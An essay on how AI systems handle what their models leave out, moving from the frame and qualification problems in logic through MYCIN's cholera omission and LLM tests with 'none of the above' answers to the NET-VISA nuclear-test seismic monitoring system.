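People who hear the story reason forwards in time. They assume that loading changed only the gun and that waiting changed nothing, so they conclude that the gun is still loaded at the time of the shot. This puts off abnormality for as long as possible. Yoav Shoham, a computer scientist then at Yale, called the resulting models chronologically minimal and designed a logic that selects them. Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription so that a programmer could give priority to removing earlier abnormalities.

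Kautz (1986), in *The Logic of Persistence*, developed a similar preference. It compares two models at the earliest time when different facts stop being true in them, and favors one model if the facts that stop in it at that time are a proper subset of those that stop in the other. It favors the intended model over the rival because the rival's gun becomes unloaded before anything in the intended model has changed.

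Kautz also described a case that this method gets wrong. You leave your car in a car park and later find that it has gone. The method implies that the car stayed there until the last possible moment before you looked, although a thief could just as well have taken it five minutes after you parked. Kautz concluded that a proper account of persistence needs a richer theory of causation, and that temporal order often works as a substitute because causes come before their effects. Hanks and McDermott similarly cautioned that if several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded.

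Hanks and McDermott had a more general objection to repairs of this kind. McCarthy had hoped that one rule, the same for every problem, would fill in whatever the programmer left out. In the repaired versions, a researcher first decides by intuition which model is right, then looks for a preference that selects it. As they put it, "The real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion." Such preferences may still be useful, but the objection means that someone has to find a suitable one for each kind of problem and justify it independently of the logic.

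The rival model would be a sensible diagnosis if the person were found alive after the shot. Provided that nobody can be both dead and alive, the four axioms would then imply that the gun was unloaded during the wait. Without that observation, the model is a bad prediction because nothing in the story suggests that the gun was unloaded.

### Listing every cause of change

Another approach uses no default rules. For each kind of change, the programmer lists the actions that could have produced it. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* credits this idea to Andrew Haas and gives the example of a robot holding an object. If the robot is no longer holding the object in the next situation, its action must have been to put that object down. The robot is therefore still holding the object after any other action, so the programmer doesn't need to write a separate frame axiom for each one.

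Schubert (1994), in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, calls such rules explanation-closure axioms, because they treat a list of explanations as complete. If a wall changes colour only when somebody paints or wallpapers it, and nobody has done either, its colour has not changed.

Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, showed how to derive these lists from the ordinary rules about what actions do. Reiter's method assumes that the rules cover every way in which the facts of interest can change, and combines them into one "if and only if" statement for each fact, called a successor-state axiom. A fact is true after an action if and only if the action makes it true, or it was true before and the action does not make it false. For the shooting story this gives:

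loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ loaded(s)

alive(result(a, s)) ↔ alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ loaded(s))

The second axiom means that a person is alive after an action if and only if the person was alive before it and the action was not a shot with a loaded gun. The death now follows by ordinary deduction, provided that loading, waiting and shooting are three different actions:

1. In S1, after loading, the gun is loaded because the action was "load". The person was alive in S0 and the action was not "shoot", so the person is alive.
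2. In S2, after waiting, the gun is loaded because it was loaded in S1. The person is still alive, because waiting is not shooting.
3. In S3, after the shot, the person is not alive, because the action was "shoot" and the gun was loaded in S2.

The axiom for "loaded" now rules out the rival model, because a gun loaded in S1 must also be loaded in S2. If the vocabulary also contains an unloading action, the programmer changes the end of that axiom so that the gun stays loaded unless the action was "unload". The proof still holds because waiting isn't unloading.

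The program with 100 actions and 1,000 facts therefore needs about 1,000 successor-state axioms instead of 99,500 frame axioms, although an axiom gets longer when many actions affect the same fact. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, credits successor-state axioms with solving the representational side of the frame problem, which is how to write down what does not change. The inferential side is the separate problem of computing this efficiently. If the program applied every axiom after each action of a 50-step plan, it would perform 50,000 updates, most of which would only confirm that a fact had not changed. Thielscher developed the fluent calculus largely to avoid that work.

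### What the list presumes

Reiter's construction strengthens "if" to "if and only if", as the holiday program did with its hotels, so the program treats any unlisted cause as nonexistent. Under the two axioms above, gunshots are the only way to die and loaded guns never jam. A programmer can add jamming, illness and damp powder, but the new axioms will still exclude whatever is missing.

Reiter's solution also needs a complete record of which actions occurred. Schubert illustrates both requirements by retelling the story with explicit times and a turkey as the victim. Joe loads the gun between times 4 and 6 and fires it between times 10 and 12. A loaded gun can become unloaded only if Joe fires it, unloads it or spins its chamber, and under a separate axiom, loading and firing are the only things Joe did. The gun is therefore still loaded at time 10, and the turkey dies.

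The program's list of causes and its record of events can each be wrong while the other is right. If Joe unloaded the gun at time 8 and nobody recorded it, the list of causes is correct but the record is incomplete. If a friend of Joe's unloaded it, the list of causes is incomplete too, because it mentions only Joe.

In Reiter's version the second list is easy to overlook, because each situation is the result of a known sequence of actions. The lecture slides *KR & R* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) include "no hidden exogenous actions, no unnamed events" among the formalism's limitations. Exogenous actions come from outside, for example from a stranger.

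Schubert argues that a program needs only practical certainty, not omniscience, to use such lists. A person watching a room for a few minutes usually knows who has moved or painted what. A storyteller who left out that Joe had unloaded the gun would be breaking the rules of storytelling. Someone who plans a shooting intends not to unload the gun first, and will try to keep other people from interfering.

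Schubert also points out a double standard. Critics complain that a list of what can change a wall's colour needs revision whenever the modeled world grows, because somebody might also spray, tile or panel the wall. Yet hardly anyone objects to the rule that painting a wall changes its colour, which is just as fragile because the painter may find that the paint has dried out. If someone secretly repaints the wall, the program can correct its record when the new colour is discovered.

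This defence works well for reasoning about short episodes in places that somebody controls or can watch. It is much less convincing for a robot in a public street, where no storyteller mentions everything relevant and no planner can keep strangers out. Correcting the record afterwards is fine when the error is about a wall, but if the program has wrongly recorded a gun as empty, someone could be shot before the correction is made.

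Some effects are also hard to define with an "if and only if" condition. In another of Schubert's examples, a robot goes to one object and, depending on its path, may end up next to others nearby. A programmer can still write that the robot comes to be next to an object only by going to it or to something near it, but a condition that is both necessary and sufficient would have to describe the path. *Explaining Explanation Closure (1996)* adds that programmers have to write Schubert's axioms by hand, that Reiter's automatic method works only for a restricted class of problems, and that neither handles actions with uncertain outcomes.

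### Potatoes, rowboats and sea monsters

All of this assumes that an action has its usual effect when its stated conditions hold. The qualification problem, usually illustrated by McCarthy's potato in the tailpipe, casts doubt on this assumption. Schubert remarks that most formal treatments of the shooting story mention the qualification problem in passing, if at all, and then assume that firing a loaded gun at the victim kills. In a collection of solutions to test problems, Schubert uses strict deduction for every problem except one version of the potato example, and suggests using probabilities for that one.

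McCarthy's other favourite example was crossing a river in a rowboat. This requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. McCarthy observes that one can keep adding such requirements until the rule for crossing is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another. In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1977) imagines a critic who insists on adding the requirement that no passing hawk drop a cow turd into the exhaust stack of a diesel boat.

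In a well-known puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that holds two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they will eat the missionaries. McCarthy imagines giving the puzzle to someone who proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out. When McCarthy rules out bridges, the person suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse. When McCarthy tells him the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

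McCarthy wanted to give the program a rule that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. Circumscription would then limit the things that prevent it to those whose existence follows from the known facts, which avoids having to list everything absent from the scene. In a version for toy blocks, moving block x onto block y puts x on y unless some z prevents the move. Further rules describe particular obstacles, such as something on top of one of the blocks or x being too heavy. If the program cannot show that any obstacle is present, it concludes that there is none and makes the move.

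According to McCarthy, this requires the language to count these "somethings" among the things that exist, but it lets a program represent the statement that the boat has something wrong with it besides a leak, even if the program has no term for the fault. The program can also infer that such a fault exists. If the missionaries row and the boat fails to arrive, the rule implies that something prevented the crossing, and if the program can exclude every obstacle it has a name for, the obstacle must be of some other kind. The airline database had no comparable way to record that something was missing from it.

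Before the crossing, however, an obstacle that the vocabulary can express differs greatly from one that it can't. Suppose the vocabulary includes leaks and there is a rule that a leak prevents crossing. The program can check whether the boat leaks, and it withdraws its conclusion if somebody reports a leak. An unreported leak is a known unknown. A sea monster is an unknown unknown for a program with no term for one. Nobody can report it except as an unspecified obstacle, the program cannot search for it, and circumscription rules it out on the same grounds as the missing bridge. After the boat has sunk, it is true that something prevented the crossing, but this doesn't help identify which rivers to avoid.

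McCarthy held that circumscription works as a rule of inference in a puzzle, because people share a convention that nothing relevant exists beyond what the text and common sense supply. For a real river crossing, he considered its result only a hypothesis. A cautious program might therefore look for further facts before carrying out its plan, but it can only look for the kinds of fact it can represent.

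McCarthy doubted that probabilities would help, partly because nobody knows how likely sea monsters are. He also argued that people settle on the normal interpretation before any odd possibility occurs to them, so they never list the monster among the outcomes to which they could assign probabilities. Gansch and Adee's astronomer had the same problem with the third planet.

In 1977, McCarthy suggested that the frame problem might be a special case of the qualification problem, so that a good solution to the latter would solve both. He had not finished the reduction at the time. Reiter's axioms instead handled non-change by assuming that the list of causes was already complete, which left the qualification problem unsolved.

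### The philosophers' frame problem

*The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* separates the technical problem that McCarthy and Hayes raised from a philosophical one. It is fair to call the technical problem solved, at least in terms of representation, for worlds where someone can list the actions and their effects. Philosophers had meanwhile begun using the name for the wider question of how a thinking being finds, among all the facts it knows, the few that matter to a decision.

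Daniel Dennett (1984), in *Cognitive Wheels*, illustrates the question with three imaginary robots. The first robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb, and the robot rescues the battery by pulling the wagon out. The robot knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the consequences of its plans. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but its bomb explodes while it is still setting aside thousands of irrelevant ones.

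Successor-state axioms would help the second robot with part of this problem, because it could take for granted that the walls keep their colour. It would still not know which of the true consequences deserved attention. In a small world, efficient programming can reduce this difficulty, for instance by reasoning backwards from the goal and ignoring facts that never come up. But Dennett is concerned with an agent that has a large store of general knowledge, any item of which might turn out to matter.

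Jerry Fodor argued that updating only the facts an action affects does not save work unless the program's vocabulary is restricted to sensible properties. In *Modules, Frames, Fridgeons, Sleeping Dogs, and the Music of the Spheres*, Fodor (1987) defines a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is switched on. Switching on the refrigerator then changes a fact about every particle in the universe, so a program that kept track of fridgeons would have to update all of them. Fodor doubted that anyone could state in general which properties are sensible.

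Hayes replied in *What the Frame Problem Is and Isn't* (1987) that this was no longer the frame problem. He argued that he and McCarthy had identified a specific difficulty in writing logical descriptions of change, and that Fodor had applied its name to much larger questions about rational thought. McDermott, who had helped to devise the shooting story, argued in *We've Been Framed* (1987) that the problem had never affected working programs. They leave a fact unchanged unless a rule changes it, and programmers have no reason to include fridgeons in them.

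McDermott's reply is a persuasive account of how programs work in practice, and Hayes was right that the wider question needs a different kind of answer from a set of axioms. But neither reply explains how to choose a vocabulary. In the programs McDermott had in mind, an engineer chose it beforehand, using common sense to include guns and leave out fridgeons. The same common sense left out the potato, which does stop the car. Fodor's question arises again whenever a program encounters something its engineer left out and has to choose for itself which new property is worth representing.

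## MYCIN and the cholera patient

MYCIN, a program built at Stanford University in the 1970s, worked on the records of real patients rather than on examples that logicians invented to test their ideas, such as the loaded gun and the leaking rowboat. It recommended antibiotics for serious infections, at first of the blood and later also of the membranes around the brain (meningitis).

MYCIN is one of the best-known expert systems, which are programs that store specialists' knowledge of a narrow subject and apply it to new cases. Edward Shortliffe developed it as a student, using medical knowledge from the Stanford physicians Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. They had reason to think doctors needed help prescribing antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter on the project's history, cites a 1972 survey of a 500-bed hospital in which a panel of experts judged 13 per cent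 of antibiotic treatments rational and 66 per cent clearly irrational.

### Rules, questions and vocabulary

Most of MYCIN's knowledge consists of rules of the form "if there is evidence that A and B are true, conclude that there is evidence that C is true". The program usually works backwards through them. To find out about C, it looks for a rule that concludes C and checks what the rule requires. If the rule requires B, it looks for rules that conclude B, and continues until it reaches something only the physician can supply, such as a laboratory result, which it then requests.

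*Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) describes the resulting dialog. MYCIN asks for the patient's name, sex and age, then about suspected bacteria, sites of infection, symptoms such as fever, and test results. The physician types single words or standard phrases, so the program doesn't have to interpret free English. MYCIN attaches measures of certainty to its diagnoses, recommends a course of antibiotics and can explain its reasoning. Because it works backwards, its questions stay relevant to its rules, but it never asks about a symptom that no rule mentions.

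McCarthy also notes that the program's vocabulary includes bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Patients are barely represented either, since the program collects facts about one patient at a time and never compares two. This would make it hard to modify the program to learn from experience.

Missing values inside this vocabulary cause less trouble. One test patient had purple spots on the skin, an important clue to meningococcal meningitis. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports that MYCIN would have treated for that disease even if the physician had overlooked the spots, because the patient's age and spinal fluid also pointed to it. The overlooked spots would have been a known unknown, which the rules allowed for.

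### Ten cases of meningitis

Yu and colleagues compared MYCIN with physicians on ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from a county hospital. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods chose the cases, which had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received was included as a tenth prescription.

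Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written which, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if a specialist considered it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (%) | Cases accepted by most specialists (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
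|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65 | 7 | 0 |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 60 | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5 | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 55.5 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45 | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest share of acceptable ratings, at 65 per cent, but the best faculty member had 62.5 per cent, a difference of only two ratings out of 80. An unacceptable rating didn't necessarily mean that the advice was dangerous. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the specialists. The other four wanted a second drug as well and rated penicillin alone unacceptable.

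The evaluation gives good evidence that MYCIN was competent at choosing drugs for meningitis, although ten cases is a small sample. Every patient had infectious meningitis, so the study did not test what the program would do with a patient outside its scope. Yu and colleagues point out that MYCIN never forgets a rare disease once somebody has added it to the knowledge base, but this advantage does not extend to diseases that nobody has added.

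### An unknown bacterium and a fatal omission

McCarthy uses examples about bacteria to illustrate the two reasons he calls expert systems "brittle": they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers planned, and they usually don't recognise their own limitations.

Researchers came to understand Legionnaires' disease, and the *Legionella* bacteria that cause it, only after MYCIN was finished. If a physician types in the name of a new bacterium, the program displays "unrecognized response". The physician can see that MYCIN can't help, and can call a specialist or open a textbook. The fix is also clear, since somebody has to add the bacterium, the relevant tests and the drugs that work against it. Some experts told McCarthy that MYCIN would be fit for sale to doctors if there were a way to keep it current like this.

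The second bacterium is *Vibrio cholerae*, which causes cholera. For a patient with it in the intestines, MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy expects that the drug would kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the two weeks were over. The likely cause of death is fluid loss from the damaged intestines, which continues while the antibiotic works. The case is hypothetical, since MYCIN was not in routine use.

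MYCIN's task was to match drugs to bacteria, and its rules were correct for that task. Tetracycline does act against the cholera bacterium. As McCarthy explains in *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of the same lecture, the rules compute a recommended treatment from facts about the patient without predicting the treatment's effects. The doctors who supplied the rules had considered those effects, but the program contains only their conclusions. This was good enough for the infections the doctors had in mind.

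The advice becomes dangerous if the physician takes "tetracycline" to be everything the patient needs. That reading makes a closed-world assumption about treatment, that whatever the program does not recommend is unnecessary. MYCIN cannot warn against this because it has no terms for death or for a disease that kills faster than a drug can cure it. The rule depends on the unstated condition that the patient lives long enough for the drug to work, and the qualification problem means that there will be other unstated conditions.

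This silent failure is worse than the visible one because the bad advice looks just like good advice. The program recognises the bacterium, the site and the drug, so nothing in its input makes it stop. Its measures of certainty don't reveal the error because they concern the diagnosis, which is correct. If the physician asked for an explanation, MYCIN could cite sound rules, which might make the bad advice more convincing.

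Under the classification of omissions used for the holiday program, *Legionella* is a missing category and fluid loss is a missing hazard. A programmer could patch the cholera example with one rule for replacing fluids. But someone would have to think of that rule first, and it would not help with the next disease that kills in some other way while the antibiotic works. A general repair would require the program to reason about several processes happening at once, which McCarthy considered a major unsolved problem of AI.

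MYCIN's failure to recognize *Legionella* is visible only if somebody types the name and the program rejects it. If a patient has Legionnaires' disease and nobody suspects it, the physician might enter a fever, a headache and some test results, all of which the program accepts. It would then try to match them to bacteria already in its vocabulary, so the missing category would cause a silent failure too.

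### Can the physician supply what is missing?

McCarthy responds to the cholera example by saying that the physician will presumably know that the diarrhoea needs treatment and will look elsewhere for how to treat it. On this view, MYCIN serves as a reference work on antibiotics, which doesn't need to cover fluids. McCarthy says the program does reasonably well as long as its user has common sense and understands its limitations.

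After the lecture, an audience member challenged this division of labour, arguing that a patient is safe only if at least two of the program, the physician and the patient have common sense. McCarthy replied that the physician is supposed to supply it, and that it is unclear whether MYCIN needs it too. *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of the published lecture, records the exchange.

McCarthy's answer is convincing for cholera, because any trained physician knows that the disease kills by dehydration. It is less convincing for the physicians MYCIN was meant to help. Its builders wanted it to stand in for infectious-disease experts when none were available, and Yu and colleagues recommended it for physicians with limited experience of particular infections. Such a physician would notice if the advice left out something every doctor knows. But the program is most useful for infections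 the physician knows little about, and there the physician could easily miss an omission that only a specialist would spot.

The meningitis study doesn't settle the matter, because it compared MYCIN with physicians instead of testing physicians who used MYCIN. Yu and colleagues left open how the program would affect patient care. Some experts told McCarthy that MYCIN was not close to usable except experimentally, because it could not recognize its own limitations. McCarthy suspected that their opinion partly reflected programmers' habit of thinking their users are idiots. Even so, the physician's check can protect a patient only if a competent person reads the advice before anyone acts on it.

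### Cyc and the attempt to write common sense down

If the physician can't always supply the missing knowledge, the program could contain it instead. McCarthy had argued for programs with common sense since 1958, but doubted that rules like MYCIN's could represent it. For instance, people who know that colliding objects often make a noise can use that fact to make a noise, avoid making one, or explain one they have heard, whereas a MYCIN-style rule would contain the fact only as a step in one procedure.

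In 1984, the year of McCarthy's lecture, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, the best-known attempt to write common sense down. The project started at a research consortium in Texas and later became the company Cycorp. Over several decades, its staff entered millions of statements in a formal language, many of them too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as the fact that dead people stay dead. They divided the statements into contexts called microtheories, which can contradict one another. For example, vampires do not exist in the microtheory for everyday life, but Dracula is a vampire in the one for fiction.

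Cyc has a mostly poor reputation in AI research, though much of the system is proprietary and has had little independent testing. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos regards it as a failure because, despite so much manual work, it never became a program that could keep learning by itself. Lenat defended it until his death in 2023. In a paper that year with the psychologist Gary Marcus, he argued that Cyc's reasoning, which people can inspect step by step, could help make language models more trustworthy.

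Cyc addresses a weakness of MYCIN. A program with terms for fluid, time and death could represent the danger to the cholera patient. It would still fail to infer the danger if nobody had entered the connection between cholera and fluid loss, or the facts from which to derive it.

### "None of the other answers"

Large language models learn much of this everyday knowledge from text, without anyone entering it by hand. They have words for dehydration and death, so they do not have the gap in vocabulary that McCarthy found in MYCIN. But a user can still impose a closed world on them by giving them a list of answers that omits the right one.

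Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice such an omission. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice test of medical knowledge, and replaced each correct answer (in one example, "Reassurance") with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of the questions. Six models, told to reason step by step, answered both versions of these 68.

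| Model | Original questions correct (%) | Modified questions correct (%) | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6 | 79.4 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2 | 61.8 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6 | 58.8 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 48.5 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9 | 42.6 | 38.2 |

The two models with the smallest drops, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would do equally well on both versions, because the medical facts had not changed. They conclude that the models rely partly on familiar answer patterns and should support doctors rather than act alone.

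The drop is real, but this isn't the only possible explanation. In an ordinary multiple-choice question, a model only has to judge which option is best. To choose "None of the other answers", it has to be confident that every other option is wrong, which is harder even for a good reasoner. Bedi and colleagues did not give the modified questions to physicians for comparison. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) suggests that lack of practice also contributes. In that study, accuracy fell from about 63 to 28.5 per cent when "None of the Above" was correct, but additional training raised it to 57.7 per cent.

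The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* noted that Bedi and colleagues had not included the newest reasoning models, such as GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Researchers have since run similar tests on later models with other question sets. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answer in about 3,150 questions from MedQA and two other sources. Accuracy fell from about 90 to 64 per cent for GPT-5-mini and from about 89 to 55 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave both models little time for reasoning, which may have lowered the scores.

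Cocchieri and colleagues also found evidence that models use patterns in the options. When shown only the four options, without the question, the three most reliable models typically chose the correct answer 40 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (October 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol, a more recent OpenAI model. It answered 171 of 172 rheumatology exam questions correctly. They also gave it 70 patient descriptions, each with a list of possible diagnoses, but 18 of the lists left out the correct one. When they added "None of the above" to every list, GPT-6 Sol never chose it, so it got all 18 wrong despite its near-perfect exam score. However, 18 cases is a small sample, and most of them were rare diseases with closely related alternatives on the list.

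A model's stated confidence did not reliably reveal the problem either. Without the extra option, every answer to the 18 cases was bound to be wrong. Madrid-García and colleagues considered a system that accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability of at least 90 per cent, and otherwise refers the case to a doctor. For six of the nine models and settings they tested, the system would have accepted at least one of these wrong answers.

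They recommend giving models an explicit option such as "other" and testing how the models use it. The testing matters as much as the option. Laya, a small open-source model, chose "None of the above" in nine of the 18 cases, more than any other model, but also in 32 of the 52 cases where the correct diagnosis was on the list.

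## Nuclear-test monitoring with an unknown number of events

Doctors can list possible diagnoses in advance, although they may miss the right one, but nobody can list tomorrow's earthquakes and explosions. A monitoring system has only the vibrations recorded at seismic stations, and has to work out from them how many events there were, and where and when each happened.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force, because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. The CTBTO, the Vienna organization preparing for the treaty to take effect, already runs a worldwide monitoring network. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 293 certified stations out of a planned 321. Some measure vibrations in the ground, others detect sound in the sea or the atmosphere, and the rest sample the air for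 radioactive material.

Software scans the recording from each seismic station and marks an "arrival" wherever the vibration rises sharply above its recent average. The next step is to decide which arrivals at different stations came from the same event, a task that the CTBTO describes as highly complex. Up to 90 per cent of arrivals are false alarms, and nobody knows exactly how long a wave takes to travel between two points on Earth.

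For many years the CTBTO used a program called Global Association for this step, which groups arrivals by rules of thumb. Arora, Russell and Sudderth (2013) report in *NET-VISA* that Global Association missed nearly a third of the seismic events in the magnitude range of interest and that about half of the events it reported were spurious. A large team of analysts corrected its list by hand.

### Putting a probability on how many things exist

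Russell (2015), in *Unifying Logic and Probability*, identifies two assumptions that close a system's world of objects: different names always refer to different objects, and no objects exist except those with names. Suppose a system knows that William's father is Bill and that Junior's father is Bill. Under both assumptions, Bill has exactly two children. Without them, he might have one child with two names, or any larger number of children. Reiter's school database relied on the second assumption, since it did not allow for an unlisted teacher.

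Most probabilistic models make the same assumptions. A Bayesian network, for example, represents uncertain quantities and the dependencies between them, but its builder has to fix the set of quantities beforehand. An open-universe probability model also assigns probabilities to how many objects exist. In 2005 Brian Milch and colleagues published BLOG, a language for writing such models. A BLOG model contains "number statements", which give the probability of each possible number of objects of some type. Other statements give the probabilities of the objects' properties and of the observations they produce.

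One of Russell's examples concerns burglar alarms that earthquakes can also set off. There are one, two or three geological regions, with equal probability, and each contains between zero and four houses. Each region either has an earthquake or does not, each house either has a burglary or does not, and each alarm either sounds or does not. A house can therefore be in four conditions, and a region in

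2 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256) = 682

There are 682 + 682² + 682³ = 317,680,374 possible worlds, and the model gives each a probability. A number statement can also have no upper limit. For example, the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of independent events, gives some probability to every whole number.

Such a model can infer an object that nobody has observed. Russell's example is Neptune, which astronomers discovered from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. The same approach would help Gansch and Adee's astronomer, whose model of two planets failed when a third began to pull on them. If the model had left the number of planets open, a third planet would have been a known unknown, and its pull would have been evidence that it existed.

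### Three arrivals

A toy version of the monitoring problem shows how to use a model to choose between different numbers of events. Three stations monitor ten places for an hour, so an event has 600 possible origins, each a place and a minute. Each origin independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an event, for an average of 0.6 events an hour. Each station has a 0.8 probability of detecting an event, and always records a detected event in the minute that physics predicts. It also has a 1 in 100 chance each minute of recording a false arrival.

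Each station records one arrival, and all three times fit a single origin. The simplest baseline is that all three arrivals are noise. Events are rare, so the odds of an event relative to that baseline start at 0.001. Each arrival the event explains multiplies the odds by about 80 (0.8 divided by 0.01), and each station that missed the event multiplies them by 0.2.

| Explanation | Calculation | Score relative to "all noise" |
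|---|---|---|
| All three arrivals are noise | | 1 |
| One event caused all three | 0.001 × 80³ | 512 |
| One event caused two, and the third is noise | 0.001 × 80² × 0.2 | 1.28 |
| One event caused two, and a second event caused the third | (0.001 × 80² × 0.2) × (0.001 × 80 × 0.2²) | 0.004 |

A single event is by far the best explanation. Two events are a poor explanation because both are rare and stations that normally detect such events would have had to miss each one.

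If the third arrival comes several minutes too late to fit the same origin as the others, the explanation that scored 512 is ruled out. The best remaining explanation is one event plus noise, but it scores 1.28, only slightly more than "all noise". If a fourth station recorded nothing, that multiplies the score by 0.2, giving 0.256, and "all noise" becomes the best explanation. With six arrivals in two consistent groups of three, two events would score 512², or about 262,000. A model with the number of events fixed at one could not find two events, and it would report an event even in an hour of pure noise.

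### How NET-VISA works

NET-VISA applies this reasoning to the whole Earth. Its number statement is a Poisson distribution with an average of 4.6 events an hour, which Arora and colleagues estimated from past records. Each event has a time, a location, a depth and a magnitude. The location usually follows the pattern of past earthquakes, but the model gives a weight of 0.001 to a uniform distribution over the globe, to allow for an explosion where no earthquake is on record.

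An event sends out several types of wave, called phases, which travel by different routes at different speeds. For each phase and station, the model gives the probability of detection and the likely errors in the measured time, direction and strength. It also describes false arrivals. The program searches for the most probable explanation by repeatedly proposing events, adjusting them and reassigning arrivals. It deletes any event whose score, calculated much as in the toy example, falls below 1.

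NET-VISA uses a station's lack of a detection as evidence, whereas classical methods typically ignore it. It is also more flexible about which phases can be grouped together. Global Association excluded one type of wave at a station unless the station had also detected a faster wave from the same event, but NET-VISA allows for the possibility that the station missed the faster wave.

Arora and colleagues tested the program on seven days of data that they had not used to estimate its settings, and judged its results against the analysts' corrected list. The CTBTO then ran its own tests, using a somewhat different list and looser rules for matching events.

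| Test | Events on the analysts' list | Found by the older system (%) | Found by NET-VISA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven days in 2009 | 832 | 69.7 | 88.5 |
| Three months of normal activity (CTBTO) | 7,898 | 75.0 | 86.3 |
| 27.5 hours after the Tohoku earthquake of March 2011 (CTBTO) | 1,078 | 69.3 | 80.0 |

In the first test NET-VISA missed about 60 per cent fewer events than the older system, without reporting more false ones. In the three-month test the reduction was smaller, at 45 per cent, but 340 of the events in that test left too few usable arrivals for either program to match them. Excluding these events, the reduction was 55 per cent. NET-VISA also had a slight advantage in the first test because it could start building an event from arrivals at auxiliary stations, which the older system could not.

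The analysts' list is incomplete, so some of NET-VISA's apparent false alarms were real events. In one case, NET-VISA combined arrivals from three stations in Central Asia into an event that was on neither the older system's list nor the analysts', and a denser regional network confirmed it. Of 132 events in the continental United States known from local stations, the analysts had listed 3 per cent and NET-VISA found 14.4 per cent.

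The CTBTO has introduced NET-VISA cautiously. Since 2018 its analysts have used the program to look for events that the older system missed. *NET-VISA in Operational and Test Environments* (2023) found that it outperformed Global Association but formed some events that broke the organization's rules for what counts as an event. Enforcing those rules reduced its advantage. Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues (2025), in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA to Incorporate Long Term Priors*, describe a version that learns its settings from five to ten years of data to keep them stable. In 2025 a working group of the treaty's member states approved this version's event list as the analysts' new starting point.

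Experts still review automatically formed events, and *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026) notes that they reject many as false.

### What the model still fixes in advance

NET-VISA leaves the number of events open, but its model fixes in advance the kinds of thing that can exist. Every event is a single point in space and time with a magnitude of at least 2, and the program treats anything weaker as noise. The model includes 14 of the more than 100 phases that seismologists distinguish. It has no variable for whether an event was an earthquake or an explosion. Arora and colleagues suggest adding a description of how an event radiates energy in different directions, which would help tell the two apart.

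The model has a category for coda arrivals, which can occur when the vibration from a wave dies away unevenly at a station and later peaks set off further arrivals. They make up as many as half of all arrivals in the CTBTO's data, and they resemble the arrival that set them off, so they don't look like random noise. Arora and colleagues found that unless the model describes coda arrivals explicitly, the program infers events that never happened to explain them. A model with an open number of events can therefore explain the effects of an unmodeled cause by adding more objects of a kind it already has.

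The model's physics is fixed too. The model assumes that events occur independently and at a constant rate, but after the Tohoku earthquake, aftershocks in that one area came at five times the normal rate for the whole planet. Even so, 98.4 per cent of the events NET-VISA reported in that test were real by the analysts' standard. The false assumption about how often events occur did little damage because the aftershocks were mostly large and many stations detected them, so the evidence outweighed it.

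The small uniform weight on location works in a similar way. An explosion in a quiet region starts with a very low prior probability, but a few well-fitting arrivals can overcome it. The designers knew that a test might take place anywhere, and they could allow for this because their vocabulary could already express an event in an unexpected place.

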